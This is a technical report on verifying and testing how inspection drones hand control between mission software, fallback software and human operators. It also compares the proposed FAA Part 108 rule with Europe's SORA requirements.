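A handover counts as failed only if the transfer has begun and no confirmation follows within a second. If the readiness check finds a mismatched lever, the mission software keeps control and no fallback is necessary.

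STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on the analysts' knowledge. Two teams can produce different lists for the same drone, and neither can show that its list is complete.

### Proving the mode logic

A model checker explores every sequence of states that a model of the software can pass through. If one of them breaks the requirement, the checker prints that sequence as a counterexample. Engineers usually write the requirement in temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". With M for the mission software, P for the person and F for the fallback software, the company's original two clauses become:

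□ (exactly one of M, P and F has authority)
□ (handover failed → ◇ F has authority)

Suppose a programmer stores authority in three separate yes/no variables. The checker might return this counterexample:

1. The mission software is flying, so M is "yes" and P is "no".
2. The operator accepts the takeover, and the flight controller sets P to "yes".
3. Before it can set M to "no", a more urgent task interrupts it.
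4. The mission software sends its next command, and the drone has two controllers.

The gap between steps 2 and 4 may last less than a millisecond, so a test pilot could fly for years without encountering it. Storing authority in one variable that can hold only one of three values fixes this by making the first clause true by construction.

The second clause requires the drone to start its fallback "eventually" but sets no deadline, so a drone that drifts for ten minutes first still satisfies the formula. A model checker that includes clocks can test the version the company needs, with a limit of one second.

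*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a check with a similar weakness. Its example is a robot that has to choose its speed by radiation level: 2 at green, 1 at amber and 0 at red. The check establishes that the specification allows every sequence of events the robot's software can produce. A robot whose software froze after a red reading and never sent the command to stop would also pass, because the check does not reject unfinished sequences.

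*Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) applies the model checker Spin to ICAROUS, a NASA prototype that keeps a drone clear of other aircraft and inside its geofence. ICAROUS contains a list of conditions, each linked to a program that deals with it. If several conditions are true at once, only the program with the highest priority runs. Running one program at a time applies the first clause of the company's requirement within the software.

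Humphrey and Muñoz modelled three components: the decision logic, the guidance program and the simulator that drives them. They fixed the flight plan at six waypoints and left out the traffic monitor and the route planner. The model checker Spin considers every possible number of time steps to the next waypoint, because the model does not include positions. They used the model to reproduce a known error and propose a correction. This shows that the method works on real drone software, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds unknown errors. None of the components represents an operator taking over, so the proof covers the software's internal switches but not the switch to a person.

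A proof also covers the model, not necessarily the program that flies. Humphrey and Muñoz translated the code into Spin's language by hand and kept the names similar so that people could compare the two. The NASA Langley team in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* used a tool to prove that the C code generated for each of its monitors for dangerous mode changes matched the monitor's specification. The team relied on randomised tests to check limits on memory and running time, and the absence of crashes.

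Engineers can also generate the mode logic from a set of rules instead of checking it afterwards. *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (2017) starts from a diagram of the drone's modes, in which pilot actions and equipment faults are events that can switch a hovering multicopter between hover, altitude hold, direct control, return and landing. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) uses the same theory to choose between a normal and a recovery mode, while a separate controller flies the drone. The generated logic blocks only what the rules forbid, and it can always reach an accepted end state.

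Handwritten logic often contains states that the drone cannot leave. Nelson and colleagues, who treat operators' commands as requests, published a list of the transitions between their drone's states. The list includes a transition into the "blocked" state, where the drone has rejected an unsafe request, but none out of it. It also has no transition out of the return to the anchor point. They have not yet verified the design formally. A model checker would immediately find both dead ends, which a reader would probably miss by assuming that the missing transitions exist.

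### Adding motion to the proof

A model without positions cannot establish that the fallback stops the drone in time. For this, engineers combine the mode logic with equations of motion in what they call a hybrid program. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) does this for a self-driving car, with a control step and a motion step that alternate any number of times. The same form fits the monitor that stops the inspection drone at a boundary:

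control: if x ≥ D, then u := any value from −a to a; otherwise u := −a
motion: x′ = −v and v′ = u, for at most t seconds, while v ≥ 0
claim: x ≥ 0 after any number of repetitions

Here x is the distance to the boundary, v and u are the speed and acceleration towards it, and D is the distance at which the monitor has to switch. The proof must show that the margin from the barrier condition, h = x − v²/(2a), never becomes negative. Under full braking, the distance left and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays the same. While the drone is free to do anything, the condition x ≥ D leaves enough room for the worst possible command during the next t seconds. The margin is therefore at least zero at the end of every repetition, however long the flight lasts.

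Describing the operator's input as "any value" assumes nothing about what the person will do, so the proof covers an operator who is tired, confused or pushing the stick the wrong way. It does assume that x is correct and that the drone can always brake at rate a. A wrong satellite position can make the first assumption false, and a failed motor can make the second false.

### Operators reduced to numbers

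A model that allows the operator any command is enough to prove that the drone stays clear of a boundary, but not that the operator will complete the inspection or recognise a problem. Some researchers therefore model the operator's behaviour too. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) combines a model of a drone flying between waypoints with a model of its operator, who decides when it circles and when it flies on. The operator model includes a threshold at which fatigue sets in and a factor by which fatigue then lowers accuracy. In the analysis, the shortest expected mission time falls if the operator tires later or loses less accuracy.

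The two models perform "circle" and "fly" together, so they leave out mode confusion, in which the operator and the drone are out of step. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from 2020. Unreliable satellite and compass signals made a drone leave position hold for a mode that held only its attitude. The operator did not notice at first and lost control, and the drone crashed.

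The company could give the modeled operator a belief about the current mode that changes only when the operator reads the display. A model checker can then search for sequences of events in which that belief is wrong while the operator is moving the sticks. One such sequence starts with a link dropout too short for the operator to notice.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes the person by a single probability, the propensity to override the software. The software keeps control while the advantage of human control stays below a limit that is inversely proportional to this propensity. If the designers halve their estimate of the propensity, the software keeps control until human control is twice as advantageous. An error in the estimate therefore directly affects when the person gets control.

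In the same scheme, a person in control gives it up only by mutual agreement. An operator who has fainted cannot agree, so the company would still need its rule that an unanswered request counts as the loss of the operator.

Operator models that use fatigue thresholds and override probabilities need measured values for them, but researchers have hardly measured drone takeovers. The company can use these models to compare shift lengths or display designs. To verify that a handover ends safely, it should let the modelled operator take any action or none.

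### Injecting failures at the moment of the switch

Tests run the real software, with timing and side effects that a model leaves out, but it is hard to trigger a failure at the right moment. *Avis* (2021) presents a tool that disables sensors just as the flight software changes mode, because programmers often handle errors badly during these changes. The tool found dangerous behaviour 2.4 times faster than the leading earlier method and uncovered 10 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, which had both been widely used for years.

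A model checker can also generate failure scenarios for testing. In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026), engineers wrote an autopilot's requirements in temporal logic and automatically added faults to a formal model. They then simulated the scenarios that the checker generated, with and without the fault detection and recovery software. This finds combinations of faults that a human tester might not think of, but only among the faults in the model.

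The most detailed results on handovers come from Chambers and his co-authors. Their tool, SaFUZZ, tests how a drone responds when an operator or an automatic safety function interrupts its mission. They applied it to Drone Response, search-and-rescue software that their research group at the University of Notre Dame has developed over eight years. Drone Response has its own mission states and runs on top of PX4, which has its own flight modes, so a takeover has to work in both systems.

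A SaFUZZ test works like this:

1. The tool picks a mission state, such as take-off, a command, such as a switch to position hold, and a delay.
2. It starts a simulated flight and waits until the drone reaches the chosen state.
3. After the delay, it sends the command through a simulated hand-held controller.
4. A decision tree judges the result. If the operator took over in mid-flight, for example, a drone that calmly completes its mission has failed the test.

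The researchers ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours on one computer, and 77 failed. The failures fell into 11 groups. Three groups came from errors in the decision tree, one from a fault in PX4 itself, and seven from real errors in mode switching. In five of those seven, the software ignored a command or acted on it only after landing. Checking only that the drone had exactly one controller would probably have missed most of these, because the software stayed in control.

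One of the errors shows how much timing matters. The researchers sent a switch to position hold during take-off, 20 times for each range of delays:

| Delay | Runs in which the software ignored the operator |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

The take-off began in one PX4 mode and continued in another, and the takeover worked reliably only in the second. The development team had not known this. When the researchers repeated the test with a real six-propeller drone, it did not respond to the pilot and took off.

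Another error nearly destroyed the drone. During a landing, a command returned control to the mission software, and the drone switched rapidly between the two modes while steering towards an old target position. In the field test, the pilot had to intervene to save it. Steering towards an old target is the same kind of fault as the idle throttle at Kanoya.

Chambers and colleagues compared these results with 18 months of normal development on the same software. Despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the developers had found only one of the seven errors. This is strong evidence that ordinary testing misses handover errors, but it comes from a single drone system, and the comparison relies partly on the judgement of the system's lead architect. It is also unknown how many errors SaFUZZ missed.

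The researchers could safely test six of the seven errors outdoors, and four of them occurred there too. The other two involved a geofence and were false alarms from the simulator, since the real drone behaved correctly. The simulator can presumably also miss errors that occur only on a real aircraft. Field tests cannot easily replace the simulator, because one person had to watch the drone's state on a screen and tell the pilot when to act. This method is accurate to perhaps a second, which is too coarse to find a fault that lasts a few milliseconds.

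Hardware-in-the-loop tests fill part of this gap. Engineers connect the real flight controller, radio and control station to a computer that simulates the aircraft's motion and sensor signals. The test runs with the timing of the drone's own processor, and a real operator can use the controls without risk. *HIFuzz* (2023), an earlier tool from the same research group, tests unexpected human inputs in stages, first with simulated people, then with real people, and finally in outdoor flights.

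For the power-line inspection, the company could inject eight faults: loss of the commands, loss of the status messages, loss of both, a frozen display, a wrong mode, a mismatched lever, a lost position and a restarted computer. Injecting each fault at each of the five steps of the handover, with ten different delays and in three phases of flight, would make 8 × 5 × 10 × 3 = 1,200 tests. These would take 27 hours in simulation at SaFUZZ's speed, and 60 hours with the hardware connected if each test takes three minutes, so the company could repeat all of them after every software update.

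### How many handovers are enough?

Suppose each handover fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n handovers without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need this probability to be at most 5%:

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At the illustrative SAIL IV limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, it requires 1.2 million handovers without a failure, which is the basis for the 120 years of flying mentioned earlier. A single failure would raise the number to about 1.9 million.

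SORA's functional tests also follow the rule of three. EASA accepts them as evidence if a designer flies 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II or 3,000 for SAIL III without a failure. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* sets the same hours. EASA does not consider the method feasible from SAIL IV upwards, where the rule would require at least 30,000 hours.

The table applies the rule to the handovers in those hours, at four per hour.

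| SAIL | Failure-free hours | Handovers | Handover failure rate ruled out | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 120 | 2.5 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| II | 300 | 1,200 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| III | 3,000 | 12,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| IV (not accepted) | 30,000 | 120,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The functional tests run for just enough hours to verify the total allowed failure rate. Handovers are allotted only a tenth of that rate, so the tests are always ten times too short to verify them. A drone could pass every functional test and still fail at handovers ten times more often than allowed.

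Even these figures hold only if the test flights include handovers. A designer can collect 3,000 hours by letting a few drones fly automatic circuits day and night, but those hours test the motors, battery and navigation, not takeovers. EASA guards against this by requiring test flights that fully represent the intended operation, including its limits, with the same procedures and crew training. Its *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) also spreads the 3,000 hours for SAIL III over a test plan and several aircraft.

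Even representative test flights can miss an error that occurs only briefly. The take-off error in Drone Response appeared only in the first few seconds of the flight, so 12,000 takeovers at a pylon would never have revealed it. Testers should therefore count handovers separately for each flight phase and each direction of transfer.

EASA also lets an operator qualify for a higher SAIL through experience. In its example, an operator approved for SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre flies 3,000 hours with no loss of control. It may then fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000, if nothing else changes and it has dealt with any new dangers in the busier area. The inspection company would need about 14 months to fly those hours. But a suburb has more radio interference than farmland, so links there may drop more often during takeovers. The company should measure this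 before counting its rural hours toward SAIL III.

The company needs far fewer handovers if it measures separately how often handovers go wrong and how often the flight recovers. Suppose one year's log shows 10 errors in 10,000 handovers. The true error rate is then below 1.7 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. To keep losses of control within 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per handover, no more than 0.15% of errors may go uncorrected. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 2,000 induced errors without a loss of control. The two results together give a confidence of at least 90%, and they require one year of logged flights and a few weeks of testing instead of 120 years of flying.

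This shortcut relies on the induced faults resembling real ones. The grid of 1,200 tests gives every fault equal weight, but in service a wrong mode may be a hundred times more common than a restarted computer. The company should use the grid to find errors in the software. For the estimate, it should draw faults at random, in proportions estimated from its logs. If a drone loses control in one of these trials and the company corrects the software, the count should start again.

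### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the handover requirement, it might have five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never has two controllers or none | a single authority variable and a model-checking proof | the code matches the model |
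| It answers every takeover request within a second | injected takeovers in every mission state | the simulator changes modes as the real autopilot does |
| A failed handover ends in a fallback within a second | a proof with clocks, and 2,000 induced errors | the induced errors resemble real ones |
| The fallback keeps the drone clear of the boundary | a proof that includes the motion | the position and the braking rate are correct |
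| Operators make at most 1.7 errors per 1,000 handovers | one year's log | the crews and the drone record every error |

The last column is the most important for a reviewer. The Drone Response developers did not know that PX4 ignored takeovers early in the take-off. If they had built a formal model from their understanding of PX4, they would have proved that takeovers always work, and the proof, the test plan and the operating manual would all have contained the same error. At least one piece of evidence for each claim should therefore come from the real autopilot, or from people who did not write the software.

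SORA already requires the operator to provide a "comprehensive safety portfolio", a set of documents showing compliance with each requirement. These documents can cover every requirement and still leave nobody responsible for the connections between them, such as the assumption that operators will follow a checklist under pressure. That assumption proved false at Nogales.

A common criticism of safety cases is that people write them to persuade and so look for supporting evidence. The company can counter this by having a separate team try to disprove each claim and by recording which attempts failed. It also has to update the case whenever the software changes, because earlier test results support a claim only if someone has checked that the change does not affect it. Amazon's crashes at Pendleton followed a recent software update.

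### Learned components

Some drones use neural networks, for example to recognise wires, choose a landing place or steer. These networks learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network can have thousands or millions of internal numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement that an inspector could read.

For small networks, formal proof is still possible. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies a drone modelled on the winged seeds of the plant *Alsomitra*. A neural network, trained on simulated flights by a conventional controller, adjusts the glide every half second. An ideal proof would show that the drone eventually reaches its target path from any starting point and stays close to it. Using a tool called CORA, the researchers proved a narrower property, that a drone starting within a certain range of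 positions reaches the region around the path within a fixed time. Depending on the airflow, the drone could stay in the air much longer than that, so the proof does not cover the whole flight.

Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are a conductor, so the company cannot prove that a network recognises conductors correctly in camera images and has to rely on tests. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one conductor in 1,000, it needs 3,000 images of conductors without a miss. The images have to be independent and include rain, low sun and every type of cable on the route. Consecutive video frames are not independent, since 3,000 frames at 30 per second show only 100 seconds of the same scene.

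The safest design keeps learned components out of the logic that transfers authority. The network can request a takeover, but formally verified conventional software determines whether and how the transfer happens. Too many requests are then a nuisance, and the run-time monitor still limits the damage if a request comes too late. However, the monitor must not rely on the same network to detect wires, or it will miss the same wires the network does.

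In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first formal proposal on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence in aviation, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that learn from data and either assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A neural network that marks wires on the operator's display would fit this scope much better than one that picks a landing place after the link has failed, when no person can intervene. The proposal is not binding, so a company that wants to fly with a learned component before final rules apply has to agree with the authority, case by case, on what evidence will be enough.

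## What regulators demand of the human and of the machine

The evidence a company needs also depends on where it flies. The FAA has proposed a rule that would leave almost all of the flying to software and remove the operator's manual control. European authorities allow manual control, but as the risk rises they ask for more proof that the drone can cope with the operator's mistakes. The inspection flight, which includes 14 minutes of manual work at the pylon, could go ahead in Europe but would need a redesign under the FAA's proposal.

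### The proposed Part 108

American companies fly most small drones under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires a certificated remote pilot and normally limits flights to within sight. To fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), they apply for waivers. Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator with 20 waivers.

The FAA (2025) published a proposed replacement, Part 108, on 7 August 2025 under the title *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, they would fly at or below 400 feet in areas the agency has approved.

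Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has been examining the text since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final rule may differ from the proposal on any of the points below. The FAA changed an earlier drone rule after public comments, dropping a plan to make drones report their identity over a network.

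Low-risk operators would need a permit, and others would need a certificate, which requires a formal safety management system and a training programme. Inspection counts as aerial surveying, and a permit for that work allows a fleet of about 25 drones weighing up to 110 pounds each. A permit covers population categories 1 to 3 of five. Category 4 begins within half a mile of a group of 100 people, and category 5 within the same distance of a group of 2,500.

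A circle with a radius of half a mile covers about 2 square kilometres. If the FAA counts everyone living in the circle as one group, a circle over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre contains 102 people and falls just inside category 4. Flying over the same farmland leads to SAIL II in Europe. DJI's *Part 108 Can Unlock BVLOS. Let's Make Sure It Works For Everyone* similarly complains that some low-risk flights would need a certificate even though they pass over nobody. The proposal would exclude products from DJI, the Chinese manufacturer of many of the drones now in use, because the United States has no agreement with China on approving drones.

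### Commands without sticks

Section 108.810 requires "simplified user interaction". In its explanation of the proposal, quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA rules out designs that rely on manual control through a stick, yoke, throttle or pedals. It gives hand controllers with joysticks as an example. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens would still be allowed, but only for simple commands such as changes in airspeed, altitude and heading.

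This changes the control loops less than it sounds. In position hold, the operator's stick sets a velocity, as airspeed and heading do together. The person would still direct the outer loop, and the software would still close the inner ones.

Beside a pylon, however, the operator needs commands relative to the structure, such as "half a metre left", rather than airspeed commands. A drone hovering in an 8 m/s wind has an airspeed of 8 m/s. If the operator lowers the airspeed to 6 m/s while the drone faces the wind, it drifts backwards at 2 m/s. The FAA might accept a button for movements relative to the structure, because its list of simple commands gives only examples. The prototype by Nelson and colleagues, in which software checks each small movement before the drone makes it, could be a starting point.

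Inspecting a pylon by button would have a safety advantage, because the software would fly the drone throughout and the operator would only use buttons to request changes. This would remove the flight's two planned handovers, and with them the risk of a stick being in the wrong position when control changes. But the inspection would be slower and less flexible. To look behind a cracked insulator, the operator would have to move the drone there in steps or have the software plan a path among the wires, and that path would need evidence that isn't required for a manual approach.

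### A supervisor and a coordinator instead of a pilot

Part 108 would make the company responsible for safety, whereas Part 107 relies on an individual pilot. Badgi (2026) points out in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the company would also become responsible for training. It would appoint an operations supervisor, whom the FAA describes as the final authority on the safe operation of all the company's drones. The company would judge whether the supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise to qualify.

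A flight coordinator would watch the drones in the air and, according to the FAA fact sheet, intervene when necessary. The coordinator would not need a pilot certificate, but would need five hours of supervised experience on the same make and model within the past 12 months. The company would not need a coordinator if the manufacturer's FAA-accepted operating instructions did not call for one.

Five hours is ten inspection flights, which a trainee could finish in one shift. If the link drops once an hour, the trainee would see about five lost links, but probably no failed motor or false landing signal, which are the events that would require a decision from a coordinator.

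The manufacturer would also set the number of drones per coordinator. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, cites a further limit in section 108.210(b), which says that no coordinator may have more aircraft than he or she can safely manage in normal flight or in emergencies. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to state a high number, and the experiments on fleet size found that the safe number depends on the coordinator's tasks. The FAA should therefore ask for tests with the coordinator's actual tasks and with several drones in trouble at once.

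The proposal limits fatigue more precisely than it limits workload. Coordinators could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 a week, with ten hours of rest before each shift and one day off a week. Fourteen hours is a long shift for someone who watches automated flights, because attention drifts quickly.

### When communications fail

Under this scheme, if the link is lost, the coordinator can no longer send its few simple commands, but the drone keeps flying itself. When the link recovers, it carries no stick position to the drone, so the accident at Kanoya could not happen in the same way. An old button press could still arrive late, so the drone would still have to discard outdated commands.

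To improve radio links, the FAA also wants to bar drones in population category 2 and above from the unlicensed 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands, which most drones use today and share with Wi-Fi. Category 2 starts within a mile of a group of ten people, so the ban would apply almost everywhere except empty countryside. DJI replies that drones have flown safely on these bands for years and that operators can survey the radio environment before a flight.

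A coalition of drone groups led by Pilot Institute also argues, in DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108*, that interference only triggers the automatic return and the drone "doesn't fall out of the sky". That is true of most lost links. But the automatic return needs satellite positioning, which the same interference may disrupt, and a drone beside a pylon can hit a crossarm as it climbs to return. A poor link makes the drone use its fallback more often, so the coalition's argument depends on how reliable the fallback is.

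Afterwards the company would have to report general flight data and events including unplanned landings, loss of control and property damage above $500, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. DJI and the coalition want to report incidents only. The FAA would then know how many handovers failed but not how many were attempted, so it couldn't calculate a failure rate. Monthly totals of flights, handovers and lost links would provide the missing data without sending the manufacturer every flight log, which DJI finds the most burdensome part.

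### The dispute over manual control

The FAA argues that the drone industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, and that the pilot's role will keep shrinking. This is accurate for parcel delivery. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* mentions that Zipline, which delivers by drone on four continents, had passed a million commercial deliveries by April 2024. The FAA-sponsored simulator study of simplified controls also supports the agency's case, though it had only six participants. So do the Predator and Reaper accidents, most of which began with a lever in the wrong position or a pilot who misread the mode.

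Automated drones have accidents too, however. The two Amazon drones at Pendleton shut down their motors in flight without any pilot error, and the two that hit the same crane in Arizona were following their planned routes. Removing the manual controls eliminates the pilot's errors but not the software's, so the argument for safety then depends entirely on the quality of the software.

The proposed test of that quality is undemanding. DroneXL reports that a drone model would have to fly 150 hours without a failure that leads to an unsafe condition. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below one per 50 hours. EASA's functional tests take 300 hours at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III. The FAA would also require redundant power and propulsion and a declaration that the design meets accepted standards. The 150 hours are therefore only part of the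 evidence, and they could not show that software is safer than a pilot.

DJI and the coalition object that the rule would exclude most of the long-distance flying companies do now. Security patrols, police first-response flights and inspections often switch between automated flight and manual control. DJI says section 108.810 would exclude even its Dock, a box from which a drone takes off and lands by itself, because the system keeps a pilot in the loop. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which summarised the comments, found that industry groups and many operators raised the same objection.

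The FAA would stop issuing BVLOS waivers under Part 107 at the same time, which makes the problem worse for them. The inspection company would then have no way to inspect pylons with a hand-flown drone from 7 kilometres away. It could station a second pilot within sight of each pylon, but the cost would defeat the purpose of the long flight. Police forces have another option, because public agencies can fly under separate authorisations that the proposal does not replace.

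The coalition therefore proposes a separate path for low-risk flights with a person in control. Certificated pilots would add a BVLOS rating to their certificate by passing a knowledge test, and would need ten hours on each type of drone they fly out of sight. They could fly existing drones without new airworthiness approval, using control sticks or simple pre-programmed routes. The path would cover agricultural flights below 50 feet, flights slightly beyond visual range, and flights close to structures.

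Its supporters cite the precedent of night flights and flights over people, which the FAA first allowed by waiver and then under general rules once operators had proved them safe. But neither DJI nor the coalition gives an accident rate for manual BVLOS flights. DJI also stands to gain from sales, and Pilot Institute from training courses. The best available figure, the Dutch association's one departure per 100,000 flight hours, supports the coalition's case. But the Dutch crews work to audited procedures, and the coalition's plan would require little more than a manual from low-risk operators.

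Ten hours on type, or 20 inspection flights with 40 handovers, is also weak evidence of skill at handovers. If a pilot makes no mistakes in those 40 handovers, that shows only that their error rate is below 7.5%, with 95% confidence. The company's safety budget is based on a rate of about one in a thousand.

DroneUp, a delivery company that would benefit from automation, opposes removing the remote pilot role and calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term that falls short of established safety positions. Drone U's *Part 108*, from another training company, suggests that commenters ask the FAA to preserve manual override for degraded conditions.

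Manual override would be hardest to use in degraded conditions, just when operators wanted it. A coordinator who has not flown manually for months would take over a drone that already has a fault, after a delay of perhaps 12 seconds. For a sudden failure in transit, the software's fallback is the better choice. The case for manual control is much stronger in planned close work, where the drone is hovering, the operator is ready and the software may not recognize a loose clamp.

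A rule could distinguish between these cases by testing the result of a command instead of the device that sends it. The FAA could allow sticks on drones that stay clear of people, boundaries and obstacles whatever the operator commands. The proof of the boundary monitor described earlier already treats the operator's input as "any value". DJI hints at this solution when it mentions the flight envelope protection and pre-programmed paths of existing drones. Inspectors would find such a rule harder to enforce, because anyone can see whether a control station has a joystick, but checking a run-time monitor takes evidence and expertise. A drone with sticks would also still have more modes for the operator to confuse.

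### Helicopters on the same power line

AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the comments concerned right-of-way. At present, drones give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposed rule, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a Part 108 drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over areas in the densest population category.

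The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the Air Line Pilots Association and other groups fear that this raises the risk to crewed aircraft, according to Jack Daleo of FLYING. The National Agricultural Aviation Association wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft."

The FAA would not require drones to detect and avoid other aircraft on "shielded" flights, those within 50 feet of power lines, bridges, railways and pipelines, because it expects few aircraft there. The most concrete evidence comes from the helicopter association VAI, whose *Part 108* reports that a small sample of its members flies more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of structures, over 25,000 of them within 50 feet. These hours show that aircraft use this airspace, but not how often a drone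 and a helicopter would be at the same structure at the same time.

The inspection drone could well meet a helicopter, because helicopter crews inspect the same lines. If a helicopter flies along the line at 20 m/s towards a drone coming the other way at 15 m/s, a pilot who spots the drone at 300 metres has less than nine seconds to recognise it and turn away, with wires on one side. At that distance, a drone one metre across looks little more than a third as wide as the full moon. The drone can receive the helicopter's position broadcast from much farther away, so it makes more sense for the drone, which has the better information, to give way.

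This still does not address helicopters that broadcast nothing. The FAA considered requiring broadcasts from all aircraft at low altitude, which DroneUp supports. In January 2026 the FAA (2026) reopened the comment period to ask about alternative devices, including portable ones. Around power lines, scheduling is also a cheaper option. A drone company needs the line owner's permission to fly shielded, and the owner usually knows which helicopter crews it has hired and when, so it can schedule drones and helicopters at different times.

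The width of the shield matters for the drone's own control as well. The coalition wants 200 feet and would accept 100. Suppose the drone flies 5 metres from the nearest conductor, and its run-time monitor has to stop it inside the shield after any wrong command. With the switching rule and the 7-metre allowance for position and map errors used earlier, the top speeds are:

| Width of the shield | Room for the monitor to stop the drone | Highest speed |
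|---|---|---|
| 50 feet (15 m) | 3 m | 3.8 m/s |
| 100 feet (30 m) | 18 m | 11.7 m/s |
| 200 feet (61 m) | 49 m | 20.2 m/s |

At 3.8 m/s, the 7.2-kilometre flight to the pylon would take more than half an hour and use nearly the whole battery. The 50-foot shield therefore suits the close inspection but not the transit, for which the drone would need equipment that detects other aircraft. A 200-foot shield would cover the transit at full speed, but would also include more of the airspace that VAI's members use.

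### Europe's objectives for human error

European authorities assume that a remote pilot is in charge and will make mistakes. Annex E of SORA describes what each safety objective requires at low, medium and high robustness. Five of the 17 objectives directly concern handovers. A dash in the table means that the company does not have to show the authority anything.

| Objective | SAIL I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
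|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational procedures | low | medium | high | high | high | high |
| Crew training | low | low | medium | medium | high | high |
| Automatic protection of the flight envelope from human error | – | – | low | medium | high | high |
| Safe recovery from human error | – | – | low | medium | medium | high |
| An interface suited to the task | – | low | low | medium | medium | high |

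**Protection of the flight envelope.** At low robustness, no single wrong input in normal conditions may push the drone outside its flight envelope (the speeds and tilts at which it stays controllable) or keep it from recovering in time. At medium and high robustness, the drone must stay inside the envelope, or return to it in time, after one or more errors. Unlike the low level, these levels also require the developer to follow a standard that the authority accepts.

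This objective would have helped with reverse thrust at 14,000 feet, but it does little at the pylon. If an operator mistakes direct stick control for position hold, the drone can drift into a conductor at 1 m/s while almost level and well inside its flight envelope.

The objective on recovery from error covers mistakes by anyone involved, such as a technician who loads the payload badly or forgets to raise an antenna. Systems that detect such errors or recover from them have to follow industry best practice at the low level and accepted standards at higher levels. Examples include a check that compares lever positions before a transfer and a function that makes the drone hover when it is unclear who is in control.

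At every level of robustness, displays and controls must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to errors, and only the required evidence changes. Inspection or analysis is enough at low robustness, the company needs demonstrations or simulations at medium, and the authority watches the evaluation at high.

The inspection flight over the suburb is at SAIL IV, so the company would have to demonstrate its interface. If five operators each perform ten takeovers without misreading the mode, the company has reasonably met the requirement. Statistically, it has shown only that operators misread the mode in fewer than 6% of takeovers, assuming the trials are independent. A sensible authority would also ask for faults in some of the trials, such as a frozen display or an unexpected mode change.

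At low robustness, the company declares that its training suits the operation. At medium robustness, it has to have a syllabus, provide theoretical and practical training, and test its contingency and emergency procedures in flight or in a valid simulation. At high robustness, an outside body also approves the syllabus, checks the crew's competence, and validates the procedures and the tests.

From SAIL II upwards, the company has to test its contingency procedures, which include taking manual control during the transit. The test requirement does not mention normal procedures, such as the planned takeover at the pylon, although the company performs that takeover 5,000 times a year, a few metres from live wires. The company should test both takeovers, since the planned one is more frequent and offers more opportunities for error.

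EASA notes that automation may leave the pilot no room to intervene, which raises the question of what these objectives mean for a drone that nobody can steer. Human errors then come from people preparing the flight, who may draw a bad route, enter the wrong height for a crane or load the wrong map hours before take-off. The objective on recovery applies to them too, but envelope protection does not help, because a drone can follow a bad route without leaving its flight envelope.

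### Who checks the design

In the European system, at SAIL I to III, the company declares that the design meets the objectives, usually with the manufacturer's help, and the national authority decides whether to accept the declaration. At SAIL IV, EASA examines the design and issues a design verification report. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate from EASA, the kind of approval manned aircraft need.

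A company that inspects lines over farmland at SAIL II therefore needs no outside engineer to check its flight software. If a suburb along the line raises the operation to SAIL IV, the company needs either a drone model that EASA has verified or a new route. This requirement pushes small companies towards routes over empty land, which improves safety, and towards a few verified models, which improves safety only if those models handle takeovers well.

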